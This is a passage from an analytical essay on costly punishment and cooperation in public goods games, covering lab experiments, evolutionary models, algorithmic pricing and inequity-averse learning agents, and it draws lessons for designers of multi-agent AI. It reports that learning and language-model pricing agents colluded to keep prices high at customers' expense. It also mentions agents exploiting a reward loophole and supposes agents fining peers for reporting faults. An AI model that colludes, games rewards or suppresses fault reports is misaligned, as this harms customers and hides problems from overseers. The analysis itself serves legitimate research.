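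*In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) repeated the comparison with 120 students in Melbourne, who played 30 rounds in groups of four. In the second half of the game, groups without punishment earned 22.7 tokens per player per round, while groups with a single, anonymous opportunity to punish in each round earned 27.7. A third set of groups could also punish people for having punished. They contributed far more than the groups without punishment but earned only 24.3 tokens, which was not significantly more than those groups earned. With only ten groups in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest gain, but the long-run benefit of punishment seems much less certain when those punished can retaliate.

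### When people fine cooperators

The arithmetic so far assumes that the fines fall on free riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, found that in many places a large share of the fines fell on other players instead. They ran the four-player game from the worked example, with the same stakes, fee and fine, in 16 cities. The 1,120 participants, all undergraduates of similar age and background, played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in the same groups throughout.

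People in every city punished free riders by similar amounts, but antisocial punishment varied enormously. It was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham. In Muscat and Athens, where it was most common, people punished those who had contributed more than they did about as harshly as those who had contributed less.

The table gives average contributions out of 20 tokens in eight of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
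|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Among students in the 16 cities, those in Melbourne cooperated least without punishment, and the option to punish almost tripled their contributions. In Athens, the option did not increase cooperation, so whatever students spent on fees and fines was a net loss. Across the cities, the correlation between antisocial punishment and average contributions was −0.90. In five cities, the option to punish made no significant difference to contributions.

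Herrmann and colleagues also compared individual groups and found that each extra point of average punishment aimed at free riders was associated with about 0.5 tokens more in later contributions. Each extra point of antisocial punishment was associated with 2.2 tokens less, or 1.3 less after adjusting for differences between cities. A few misdirected fines can therefore cancel the benefit of many well-aimed ones. One likely reason is that free riders who expect to be fined whether or not they contribute have little to gain from contributing.

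The most obvious motive for antisocial punishment is revenge. In most cities, people punished cooperators more after receiving fines in the previous round. Herrmann and colleagues also consider other motives, such as a desire to dominate, dislike of people whose generosity makes others look bad, and a wish to push a fairly generous member to give more. Their definition compares the target only with the punisher, so if a member who gave 5 tokens fines one who gave 8, the fine counts as antisocial even if everyone else gave 20. In their *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?*, Fu and Putterman examine a different division, between "perverse" and "normal" punishment, which might better explain how people react to being fined.

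Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where people are more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law is weaker. Otto (2026) goes further and attributes most of the variation in cross-national cooperation experiments to culture. Sixteen groups of students are too few to establish what causes the pattern, but they do show that the same rules can produce opposite results in different populations. A developer who relies on results from Boston or Zurich assumes that the agents will behave like the students there.

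### Why punishing cooperators can last

Many evolutionary models of punishment allowed only contributors to punish and only free riders to be punished. Rand and Nowak (2011) removed this restriction in a public goods game that players could decline to join in return for a small fixed income. In this game, contributors tend to displace people who stay out, free riders displace contributors, and people who stay out displace free riders. Each type can protect itself by fining the type that threatens to displace it, so people who stay out can protect themselves by fining contributors, which is a form of antisocial punishment. With every form of punishment available, punishment no longer increased cooperation, and natural selection favoured substantial antisocial punishment under a wide range of conditions.

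Punishment does better in some other models. In Salahshour (2021), *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, players contribute to a common punishment pool after the public goods game, and punishment of free riders evolves and promotes cooperation. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, also allowed every strategy and found that coordinated punishment can emerge, but that antisocial and opportunistic behaviour limits how long it lasts. The results differ because the models use different rules for who can punish whom and who gives up payoff to fund it.

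*Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) raises a more basic problem, which is that punishment can stabilize a norm whether or not it benefits the group. Suppose a norm requires each member to do something that costs it c, and the others will fine any violator a total of f. A member does better by following the norm whenever f is greater than c, regardless of the benefit to the group. If the members also fine anyone who fails to punish a violator, a member does better by punishing too, as long as that fine exceeds the fee for punishing. The norm is then stable whether it requires members to contribute everything, contribute nothing or follow an arbitrary dress code.

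The stability of punishment is easier to explain than its origin. In Henrich and Boyd's (2001) summary, the 1992 paper also found that punishment may spread at first if punishers gain more than they lose by punishing, but that second-order free riding keeps it from becoming more than modestly common.

An anger-like disposition in AI agents is therefore only as good as the norm that triggers it. If a group of software agents comes to treat reporting a fault as disloyal, and "angry" agents fine those who do it, the fines will keep faults hidden as effectively as fines for contributing too little would keep contributions high.

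### Three hundred and sixty versions of the game

By this point, both sides could cite good experiments, but those experiments differed in length, group size, payoffs and participants all at once, so it was hard to tell which differences mattered. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of the dispute so far. Its researchers, including David Rand, who had also worked on *Winners don't punish*, varied 14 features of the game together. They recruited 7,100 people online, who made 147,618 decisions under 360 different conditions.

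Groups had between 2 and 20 members and played between 1 and 30 rounds. A contributed token returned between 0.06 and 0.7 tokens to each member. A unit of punishment cost 1 to 4 tokens, and each token spent removed 1 to 4 from the target. Some groups could chat, reward one another, see everyone's earnings, see who had punished whom, or see how many rounds remained. In some games players could contribute any amount, while in others they had to contribute everything or nothing. Tokens started either in the players' own accounts or in the pot, from which players could withdraw them.

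Alsobay and colleagues first ran 320 conditions, generally once each. The conditions were paired, and the two in each pair differed only in whether they allowed punishment. They used the results to build statistical models, which they then tested on 20 new pairs, with 8 to 12 games in each condition.

To compare such different games, they used a scale on which a group scores 0 if nobody contributes and 1 if everybody contributes everything and nobody punishes or rewards. The group in the worked example scores 0.75 if nobody punishes the free rider and −0.25 if all three contributors do.

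On average, the results support the sceptics. The option to punish raised contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment in the first stage and from 74% to 82% in the second. But the efficiency score fell from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first stage and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, though the second drop might be due to chance.

The effect of punishment varied widely around the averages. In the first stage, it ranged from a 43% gain in efficiency (from 0.56 to 0.80) to a 44% loss (from 0.78 to 0.44). In the second, it ranged from a 29% gain (from 0.63 to 0.81) to a 44% loss (from 0.72 to 0.40).

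The gain of 43% is the least reliable of these figures. Most conditions in the first stage ran only once, so Alsobay and colleagues had to sort them into 20 clusters of similar games before they could estimate the uncertainty. Punishment lowered efficiency in 15 of the clusters, but most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to mean much. The highest and lowest of 20 noisy estimates tend to exaggerate the true range. Alsobay and colleagues calculate that only about a third of the variation reflects real differences between conditions, and the rest is sampling error. They found evidence that some of the differences are real, so the rules of the game probably determine whether punishment helps, but its effect varies less between games than the headline figures suggest.

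The average loss also may not hold in general. These participants contributed nearly three quarters of their tokens even when nobody could punish them, about twice as much as people in Fehr and Gächter's lasting groups did. When most people already cooperate, punishment has little free riding to correct, but members can still waste tokens on it.

### Which rules decide the result

Alsobay and colleagues used models to predict how efficient a group would be with punishment, given the rules of the game and the group's efficiency without punishment. Including this baseline matters because groups that can talk tend to cooperate better even without punishment. To measure a rule's importance, they shuffled its values among the new experiments and checked how much worse the best model's predictions became.

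| Rule | Rise in prediction error when shuffled | Effect on efficiency with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Players can chat | 60% | Raises it |
| Tokens start in the pot | 18% | Raises it if players can contribute any amount, lowers it if they must choose all or nothing |
| More rounds | 11.5% | Raises it only if players can chat |
| Players can reward one another | 4.6% | Raises it |
| Larger fine for the same fee | Close to zero | No clear effect |

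Communication was more than three times as important as any other factor. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that players who can talk agree on what everyone should contribute and who deserves a fine, so they punish less arbitrarily and don't all fine the same person. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

Punishment also did better as the number of rounds increased, but only when players could chat, presumably because they settled on a norm early and then rarely had to enforce it. This benefit was smaller when players could see one another's earnings. They may have become less willing to punish once they saw that those who didn't punish were earning more, or they may have feared revenge.

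This seems to conflict with Gächter, Renner and Sefton, and with Engelmann and Nikiforakis, who found long-run gains in groups that did not chat, but differences between the experiments may explain much of the conflict. Those experiments used groups of three or four, while Alsobay and colleagues averaged over groups of up to 20, in which it is harder to agree without talking. Alsobay and colleagues' games also stopped at 30 rounds rather than 50. In the Melbourne experiment, people who could not punish contributed only about a quarter of their tokens, which left much more room for improvement. More time, even without communication, probably helps small groups with a serious free-riding problem, but it is not a dependable remedy.

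The ratio of fine to fee hardly mattered, which is surprising because a larger fine destroys more each time someone imposes it. But a larger fine may also deter more free riding, and the two effects could roughly cancel out. Alsobay and colleagues warn that their model may instead have picked up accidental patterns in the first set of games. A test on 20 new experiments can also easily miss a moderate effect.

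The best model was a form of linear regression that includes pairs of rules as well as single rules and shrinks the less useful terms towards zero. It explained 53% of the variation in the new experiments. Its typical error was about 4.5 percentage points of efficiency, compared with 7.1 for assuming that punishment has no effect. Alsobay and colleagues gave the same prediction task to 500 members of the public and 53 academics. Each group's average prediction was barely better than always guessing the average result from the first stage, and no individual beat the model.

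The best member of the public came extremely close, though, and only six of the academics were contacted because they had published on public goods games. The comparison therefore reflects less badly on specialists than it seems to. Even so, the academics did no better than the public, which suggests that people can know which factors matter without knowing how they will combine.

### What a designer can do about the waste

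The study appeared in *Science* in April 2026. In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), Abdullah Almaatouq, who worked on the study, warns of "a large gap between these stylized games and real-world settings". Developers of AI agents are unusual in that they can often choose the rules their agents play by and make those rules resemble the favourable conditions.

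Such a developer would let the agents talk to one another and would keep the same group together for a long time. Each agent's share of the work or budget would go into the common pool by default, and the agent could withdraw any part of it. If the agents could only contribute everything or nothing, that default would probably do harm.

A developer can also make changes not tested in these experiments. If the system records contributions accurately, it can reject any fine on an agent that gave at least the group average. This would prevent most of the punishment that did the damage in Athens and Riyadh, although it would not help if the average reflected a bad norm.

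The system could also return fines to the group instead of destroying them. In the four-player game, the loss from each token spent on punishment would then fall from 4 to 1, and fewer than 2 extra tokens of contributions would make up for it. But if the three other members shared the fine of 3 equally, the punisher would get back the token it spent and could fine anyone for free. Returning fines therefore makes sense only if the system also limits whom agents may punish.

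Rewards need similar care. In one game, 15 players used the chat to organise a ring in which they spent all their tokens rewarding one another. Because each reward was worth more than it cost, the group reached an efficiency score of 27, on a scale where full cooperation scores 1. Alsobay and colleagues excluded the game as an outlier. AI agents that can talk and are good at maximising payoffs would probably find such loopholes more often than people do.

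These recommendations are all based on human behaviour, which language models may not share. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that the option to punish lowered contributions in four of the nine models it could compare, and *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that models punished the wrong targets. Researchers are already using the data from Alsobay and colleagues to check how well language models can simulate human players, as in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026). Until such simulations are reliable, a developer would do better to run the same group of agents with and without punishment and compare their earnings rather than their contributions.

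## The case for enforcement without anger

A developer who can choose the rules of the game may not need agents that punish out of anger. Agents that expect to meet again can punish out of self-interest, while those that will never meet again can make binding commitments in advance or set up an institution that penalises free riders on behalf of the group.

### Punishment that pays for itself

Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma and both follow grim trigger, meaning that each cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round. The economist James Friedman used a rule of this kind in 1971 to explain how rival firms could keep prices high without an agreement.

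Let δ be the weight a player gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. It is lower for impatient players and for games that may end soon. For a perfectly patient player with a three-in-four chance of another round, δ is 0.75. Against a partner who follows grim trigger, a player who always cooperates gets

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A player who defects gets T once and P in every round after that:

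T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ and rearranging shows that cooperating pays at least as well when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is what a defector gains in the current round, and the bottom is that gain plus R − P, which it loses in each later round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for T, R, P and S, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. At that weight, cooperating and defecting are both worth 6. At a weight of 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5.

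The threat is believable even without anger. A player that expects its partner to defect permanently gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so punishing is in its own interest.

Fining a free rider can also be profitable. In the four-player public goods game, reforming a free rider takes 5 tokens of punishment and earns each contributor 8 more tokens a round. If the free rider reforms for good, a contributor who pays all 5 tokens alone recovers them when δ is at least 5/13, or about 0.38. Second-order free riding remains a problem because each contributor would earn more if another one paid.

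The argument for grim trigger assumes that players can see what their partner did, recognise that partner when they meet again and never know which round is the last. If they know the last round, nobody can punish a defection in it, so both defect. Defecting in the second-to-last round therefore has no further consequences either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they never cooperate. Under grim trigger, a single mistaken defection also ends cooperation for good, so much of the later theory concerns more forgiving rules such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move.

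Even when δ is high enough, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because two players who expect each other to defect will both defect. In the experiment by Dreber and colleagues, the chance of another round was three in four, above the threshold of two thirds or one half, depending on the stakes. But without the option to punish, people cooperated less than half the time.

In a one-off encounter, the weight on the next round is zero and no payoffs can satisfy the condition. Anonymity has the same effect, because a defector loses nothing if its next partner doesn't know what it did. Defenders of anger take their best examples from such encounters, including Jones's stolen briefcase and the fines that students imposed on strangers in Fehr and Gächter's experiment.

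Developers partly determine how often AI agents will be in that position. A platform that gives every agent a lasting identity and a public record turns a series of meetings with strangers into something close to a repeated game. This fails if an agent with a bad record can register again under a new name.

### Sellers that learn to punish

Some of the best evidence that agents can discover punishment on their own comes from research on pricing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market with two sellers. Each product costs 1 to make. If each seller charges whatever is best for it given the other's price, both charge about 1.47, while a monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92. Sellers cooperate by keeping the price high and defect by undercutting each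 other.

The programs used Q-learning, a method that stores an estimate of long-run profit for every action in every situation. A situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so 15 possible prices gave 225 situations and 3,375 estimates. After each period, the program updates the estimate it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation),

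where α sets the speed of learning. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tries one at random. Nothing in this procedure refers to fairness or to the other seller's profit.

The pricing programs settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive one, although nobody had told them to collude and they could not communicate. When one seller cut its price, the other did too, and then both gradually returned to the high price. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) points out that they would never have returned to it under grim trigger.

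Economists now dispute whether this is punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market, switched off their learning and repeated the test. In 92% of pairs, a seller that cut its price for one period lost money overall. But when they forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other seller usually cut its price too, which is odd if the cuts are punishment, because raising a price is a cooperative move. They also calculated the best plan for a seller facing its trained partner, and it earned 17.5% more on average than keeping the price high. The sellers kept prices high because they had never tried such a plan.

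In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, published the same month, Tran and Yu (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. Their Q-learning sellers responded to a price cut by cutting their own prices 1.3 times as much. A seller maximising only its current profit would have cut its price by less than half the original cut.

Both papers find that a seller who cheats once and then returns to the high price loses money. Agents that only maximise reward can therefore learn to make this kind of cheating unprofitable, but the protection is easily lost. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers from different training runs, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. A group of agents from several developers could hardly rely on such punishment.

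Q-learning is also slow and typically needs hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used a more modern algorithm that needed about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years if prices change every hour. In 36% of his tests, the sellers had learned punishments that made a one-period deviation unprofitable.

### Language models as sellers

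Language models can start setting prices without any such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave two GPT-4 sellers the same market for 300 periods and told them to maximise long-run profit. Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts. The prompt that stressed profitability brought total profits close to a monopolist's, while the one that mentioned the extra sales from undercutting led to lower prices. When they repeated the first prompt with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79.

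To find out whether fear of retaliation kept prices up, they returned to earlier points in finished runs and replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The seller's next price was higher by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sellers also tended to lower their prices after the other seller did, as punishers would, but the response was weak. Under the prompt that produced the higher prices, when one seller cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its own by about 1 cent in the next period.

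Tran and Yu tested for punishment more directly. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and compared the other seller's reaction with what it did in the original. Of the nine prompted models they tested as sellers, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut. It matched the cut in full, but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Several other models wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated. Tran and Yu also told a model to care only about the current period, and it still showed the correlation Fish and colleagues had found, so that correlation is poor evidence of punishment.

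Language models also don't clearly respond to future profits as the grim-trigger condition predicts. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a patient seller facing an impatient one settled at $1.65, well below the collusive benchmark of $1.80, which fits the theory. But when Fish and colleagues told both sellers to prefer earlier profits to later ones, the average price hardly changed, from 1.689 to 1.685.

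Tran and Yu also trained small language models by reinforcement learning. Models that trained against a tit-for-tat seller learned to keep prices high but never to punish. Models that trained against a seller that kept cheating learned to match its price cuts. When two copies of one of these price-matching models were paired, a 10% price cut was unprofitable in four of nine training runs. None of the models learned to wage the longer price war that would have stopped the cheater, though it would have been profitable, because they almost never tried one. When Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of a model's responses to cheating with a price war during training, the model learned to wage price wars, mostly in situations like those where the replacements had occurred.

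Calculation alone may not be enough for an agent to learn to punish. An agent that learns from reward can adopt only the punishments it happens to try, and one that lowers its own reward may look like a mistake before it has had time to change other agents' behaviour. A built-in tendency to retaliate could lead the agent to make those early attempts.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

The pricing experiments also show that cooperation among agents can harm everybody else. Two sellers that keep prices high solve their own social dilemma at their customers' expense. Frick cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins rose by almost a third where two nearby competitors had both adopted pricing algorithms, and did not change significantly where only one had. The study does not show whether punishment caused the increase.

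In Boyd and Richerson's model, punishment can stabilise a norm that is bad for the group. A cartel's norm is good for the group but bad for people outside it, so a developer who measures only the agents' own earnings would record it as a success. Anger would not prevent this, because an agent that regards undercutting as betrayal would enforce high prices just as firmly as one that had calculated the benefits.

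Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested ways to protect the customers. He repeated the experiment by Fish and colleagues with DeepSeek-V3.1, which raised prices less than GPT-4 had. Adding a warning to the prompt reduced the overcharging but did not end it. Deducting expected legal damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a third seller that set random prices pushed them lower still. The damages are a form of enforcement without anger, but they are imposed from outside and break up the sellers' cooperation rather than support it.

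### Choosing to live under sanctions

Groups can also create such penalties themselves. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) tested whether people would choose to join a group that had them. In their experiment, 84 people played a public goods game for 30 rounds in groups of 12. At the start of each round, every member chose a community with sanctions or one without, then played with the others who chose the same one. In the community with sanctions, members could pay 1 token to take 3 away from another member or to give another member 1. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues later adapted this choice for language models.

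People were reluctant to join the community with sanctions at first, but 93% were in it by the last round. By then, its members were contributing 19.3 of their 20 tokens, compared with 3.2 in the other community, and earning 51.4 tokens, compared with 41.9. The most that everyone could earn at once was 52, so they were spending almost nothing on fines.

*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. The result held on every criterion in five of the cities. In Oxford, only 64% of participants ended in the community with sanctions. In both Oxford and Warsaw, members of that community did not earn significantly more than people outside it.

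These figures are for the last round, so they leave out what members spent on fines while cooperation was being established. A more serious problem for the case against anger is that the "institution" let members fine one another at their own expense, and some of them probably did so angrily. The experiment shows that people will submit to punishment once they see that it works, but not that a group can manage without willing punishers.

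Letting someone else decide on the punishment comes closer to enforcement without anger. In a working paper by Fehr, antisocial punishment, which did so much damage in Athens and Muscat, almost disappeared when judges chose the sanctions.

### Funds and graduated sanctions

*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) models a group whose members can pay into a fund before the public goods game begins. The fund then punishes free riders, much as a police force funded by taxpayers would. In the worked example, a fund that charged each of the four members 1 token a round would leave them with 31 tokens each instead of 32, even if nobody broke the rules. After 12 rounds, they would have paid 48 tokens in total, as many as three angry contributors destroyed in a single round.

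A punishment fund has the advantage of exposing second-order free riders, who contribute but do not help pay for punishment. When everyone contributes, there is nobody to fine, so an individual punisher looks exactly like a contributor who would never punish. A member who has not paid into the fund is easy to spot, and the fund can fine that member too. In the model, funds replaced individual punishment only if they fined members who had not paid. Otherwise, those members did better and the fund collapsed. People in the laboratory have behaved similarly, though individual punishment lasted better than the theory predicted.

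Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared forests, pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that long-lasting arrangements tended to use graduated sanctions, in which a first or minor offence brings a small penalty and repeated or serious offences bring larger ones. A small first fine does little harm if the offender made an honest mistake, and the offender learns that others are watching. Some communities also rewarded the enforcers. In certain Japanese villages, patrols who caught someone breaking the rules on common land could demand cash and saké for themselves.

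Ostrom's penalties depend on what the offender has done. *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2025) instead varies punishment with the behaviour of the rest of the group. Its simulated players occupy a large grid, belong to five overlapping groups of five and tend to copy neighbours who earn more. Some punishers always impose the same fine. Others double both the fine and their own fee for imposing it in any group where at least half the members contribute.

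Under this rule, free riders no longer dominated the population once the basic fine reached 0.46 of a contribution. Under the opposite rule, which doubled punishment in groups where fewer than half contributed, the fine had to reach 0.54. Punishers who double their spending when surrounded by free riders lose too much and die out before they have any effect. On the border between cooperators and free riders, the same spending protects the cooperators and lets them spread.

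This 15% difference comes from the comparison with the opposite rule, although the paper presents it as a saving over uniform punishment. A lower basic fine also doesn't necessarily reduce the total paid, because these punishers pay double in cooperative groups. The broader point, that punishment achieves more where most members already cooperate, is more convincing than the exact figure.

Human anger seems to follow a similar pattern, since the students in Fehr and Gächter's study were angrier at a free rider when the other members had contributed a lot. A designer can write a rule that responds to the others' contributions in the same way, without making any agent prone to anger.

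### Who pays for the institution

Software can make some penalties automatic. In the worked example, each agent could deposit 13 tokens before the round and forfeit them if it contributed nothing. A free rider would then end with 31 tokens instead of 44, less than the 32 it would get by contributing. No agent has to decide to punish, and when everyone contributes, everyone gets the deposit back. By contrast, programming each agent to pay for fines whenever it meets a free rider would amount to giving it an anger-like disposition.

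Defenders of anger can reply that somebody still has to build the deposit system, run it and check who contributed. The same is true of judges, patrols and punishment funds. A calculating member would rather leave this work to others, so an institution moves second-order free riding to an earlier stage. Fining members who don't pay into a punishment fund helps only once enough of them support the fund to enforce the fines. People who resent free riders may be the ones who make the effort to set the fund up.

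The reply is weaker for AI agents that work for one company. The company benefits from their cooperation and can pay for the rules itself, so the agents don't have to solve the problem themselves. The company still has to make sure that whoever controls the penalties is honest. Agents with different owners may meet where nobody runs the system, keeps records or holds deposits. An agent willing to punish others even when doing so leaves it worse off is most useful there, but nobody checks whom it punishes.

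## Whether a built-in dislike of unfairness makes learning agents cooperate

Researchers who want a learning agent to punish others even when doing so lowers its own payoff often build inequity aversion into its reward. They borrow the formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed it in 1999 to explain why people share money with strangers and turn down unfair offers.

### When envy is worth the fee

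Suppose n players earn x₁, …, xₙ. Player i's utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − [αᵢ/(n − 1)] Σⱼ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ/(n − 1)] Σⱼ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

where each sum runs over all the other players j. The term xᵢ is the player's own earnings. The sum after αᵢ adds up how far the player is behind everyone who earns more, and αᵢ measures how much it minds. The sum after βᵢ adds up how far it is ahead of everyone who earns less, and βᵢ measures how much it minds that. Dividing by n − 1 turns both sums into averages. Fehr and Schmidt argued that people mind being behind more than being ahead, so α is usually larger than β.

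With two players, suppose the other one is well ahead. A player who punishes loses the fee but narrows the gap by the fine minus the fee, so its utility changes by

−fee + α(fine − fee).

Punishing is therefore worthwhile when α is greater than fee/(fine − fee), which is 0.5 for a fee of 1 and a fine of 3.

The same fee and fine lead to a very different result in the four-player public goods game. Suppose one free rider is well ahead of three contributors with equal earnings. If one contributor spends a token on punishment and the other two spend nothing, the gap to the free rider narrows by 2 tokens, which reduces the punisher's envy by 2α/3. But the punisher also falls 1 token behind each of the other two contributors, which increases its envy by 2α/3. The two amounts cancel, so the punisher ends up 1 token worse off however large α is.

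Inequity-averse agents may be willing to join in punishment that none of them would start. If the other two contributors each spend a token to punish, a contributor that keeps its own token ends up ahead of them. Spending its token too changes its utility by −1 + 2α/3 + 2β/3, which is positive when α + β is above 1.5.

For a lone punisher who is ahead of nobody in a group of n, the general condition is

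α > (n − 1) × fee / [fine − (n − 1) × fee],

and no α is large enough unless the fine is more than n − 1 times the fee.

The Fehr-Schmidt formula doesn't include how players got their earnings, so an agent that follows it dislikes being behind a lucky player as much as being behind a cheat. Human anger, by contrast, depends on how the other player got ahead. The economist Matthew Rabin argued in 1993 that people respond to intentions, repaying those who mean well and punishing those who mean them harm. The agent's disposition is closer to envy than to anger, and the two look alike only in games where players get ahead by treating others unfairly.

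### Apples, waste and a fining beam

The founding study of such agents is *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). Five agents move around a grid in something like a simple video game. Each sees only the 15-by-15 area around it and earns 1 point for every apple it eats.

In the game Cleanup, waste builds up in a body of water that feeds the apple field. Apples grow more slowly as the waste increases, and above a certain level they stop growing. An agent has to leave the field to clean the water, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more apples are nearby, and a patch that agents strip bare never recovers, so they cooperate by limiting how many they pick.

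In both games, every agent can fire a beam. The shooter loses 1 point and the target loses 50 if the beam hits, but no points are lost if it misses.

Hughes and colleagues had to adapt the formula because agents eat at different moments. If the formula compared rewards at a single instant, whoever had just swallowed an apple would look rich. They gave each agent j a smoothed reward instead,

eⱼ(t) = γλ · eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t),

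where rⱼ(t) is the reward at time t, γ is the weight the agent gives to the next step's reward compared with the current one, and λ controls how quickly earlier rewards fade. At every step, an agent receives its ordinary reward minus the two inequity terms, calculated from these running totals. It can see everyone else's total as well as its own. After trying a range of values, Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

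With these numbers, an agent has a very strong incentive to shoot. With five agents, a fee of 1 and a fine of 50, a lone punisher gains if α > 4/46, or about 0.09, and the target is still ahead after the hit. An α of 5 is more than fifty times that threshold. An agent level with three others gains immediately from hitting a fourth that is only five apples ahead, and the hit destroys 51 points. At the 3-to-1 ratio common in experiments with people, a lone punisher in a group of five would never gain, whatever its α.

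Ordinary reward-maximising agents failed to cooperate in either game. In Cleanup, giving all five agents a dislike of being ahead solved the problem. Two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group had plenty to eat. A dislike of being behind did not help. In Harvest, a dislike of being ahead helped a little when all five agents had it, but a dislike of being behind helped much more, even when only one agent had it. That agent fined the others for eating too fast, and they learned to leave apples on the trees.

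Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. The damage from overharvesting appears long after the apples have gone, so a learning agent struggles to connect the two. An envious agent falls behind as soon as another eats too much, so it fines the other agent soon after the offence. When the researchers tested this explanation by delaying the inequity signal, the benefit disappeared in both games.

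A well-timed fine makes an agent less likely to repeat what it just did. That is enough in Harvest, where cooperating means refraining from an action. In Cleanup, an agent fined for eating could respond in many ways other than cleaning the water, so fines do little to encourage cleaning.

Hughes and colleagues call the method "grossly inefficient" in Harvest because the group lost huge amounts to fines, and they compare this with the waste in experiments on people. The method did save apples, but sceptics of costly punishment would expect such losses.

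In another of their tests, agents with a dislike of being behind showed envy rather than an anger-like disposition. Two agents were in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer agent could press a button that removed the richer one's remaining apples. Agents with the dislike pressed it, although this gained them no apples and the richer agent had done nothing except start with more.

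### How the early results have fared

Researchers still use these agents as a baseline, as in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026). Recent work has supported the Cleanup result more than the Harvest result.

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained inequity-averse agents on both games again, with the same fee of 1 and fine of 50 in Harvest. The group's total return in Harvest fell to −1,935 points per episode. Losing that much would have taken about 38 hits even if nobody had eaten an apple. The agents had almost stopped harvesting or were firing at one another.

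Mohamed and colleagues did not repeat the experiment exactly. They used a different learning algorithm and seven agents instead of five, and each agent could see the whole map. The formula suggests another reason for the collapse. An agent that has just lost 50 points is far behind everyone else, so if it dislikes being behind, it has a strong reason to shoot at all of them, including those who never shot at it. Shooting can spread this way when every agent is envious, but not when one envious agent plays with four indifferent ones. In a variant that Mohamed and colleagues tuned to a weaker dislike of being behind, the agents kept harvesting.

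Benevolent agents did better than envious ones in the same game. The benevolent agents received extra reward for actions that seemed to leave the others better off, and had no reason to mind being behind. Their group earned twice as much as ordinary learners and, on average, ate its apples four times later in the episode. Agents evidently don't need punishers in Harvest if they care about one another directly, but a developer can't count on that when some of the agents belong to somebody else.

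In Cleanup, a dislike of being ahead still worked. But when it was strong, agents that could see one another's rewards stopped eating, because an agent that had just eaten looked far ahead of one that was cleaning, even if plenty of apples were about to grow for the cleaner. Mohamed and colleagues fixed this by having each agent estimate what the others were earning and what they would earn later. Each of the five agents then ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. Together they ate about 12% fewer apples than the most productive group, whose agents gained whenever the others did. That group ate 1,530 apples, but its poorest agent earned nothing.

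The fix failed when the agents could see only part of the map. Their estimates of one another's future earnings were misleading, and cooperation collapsed.

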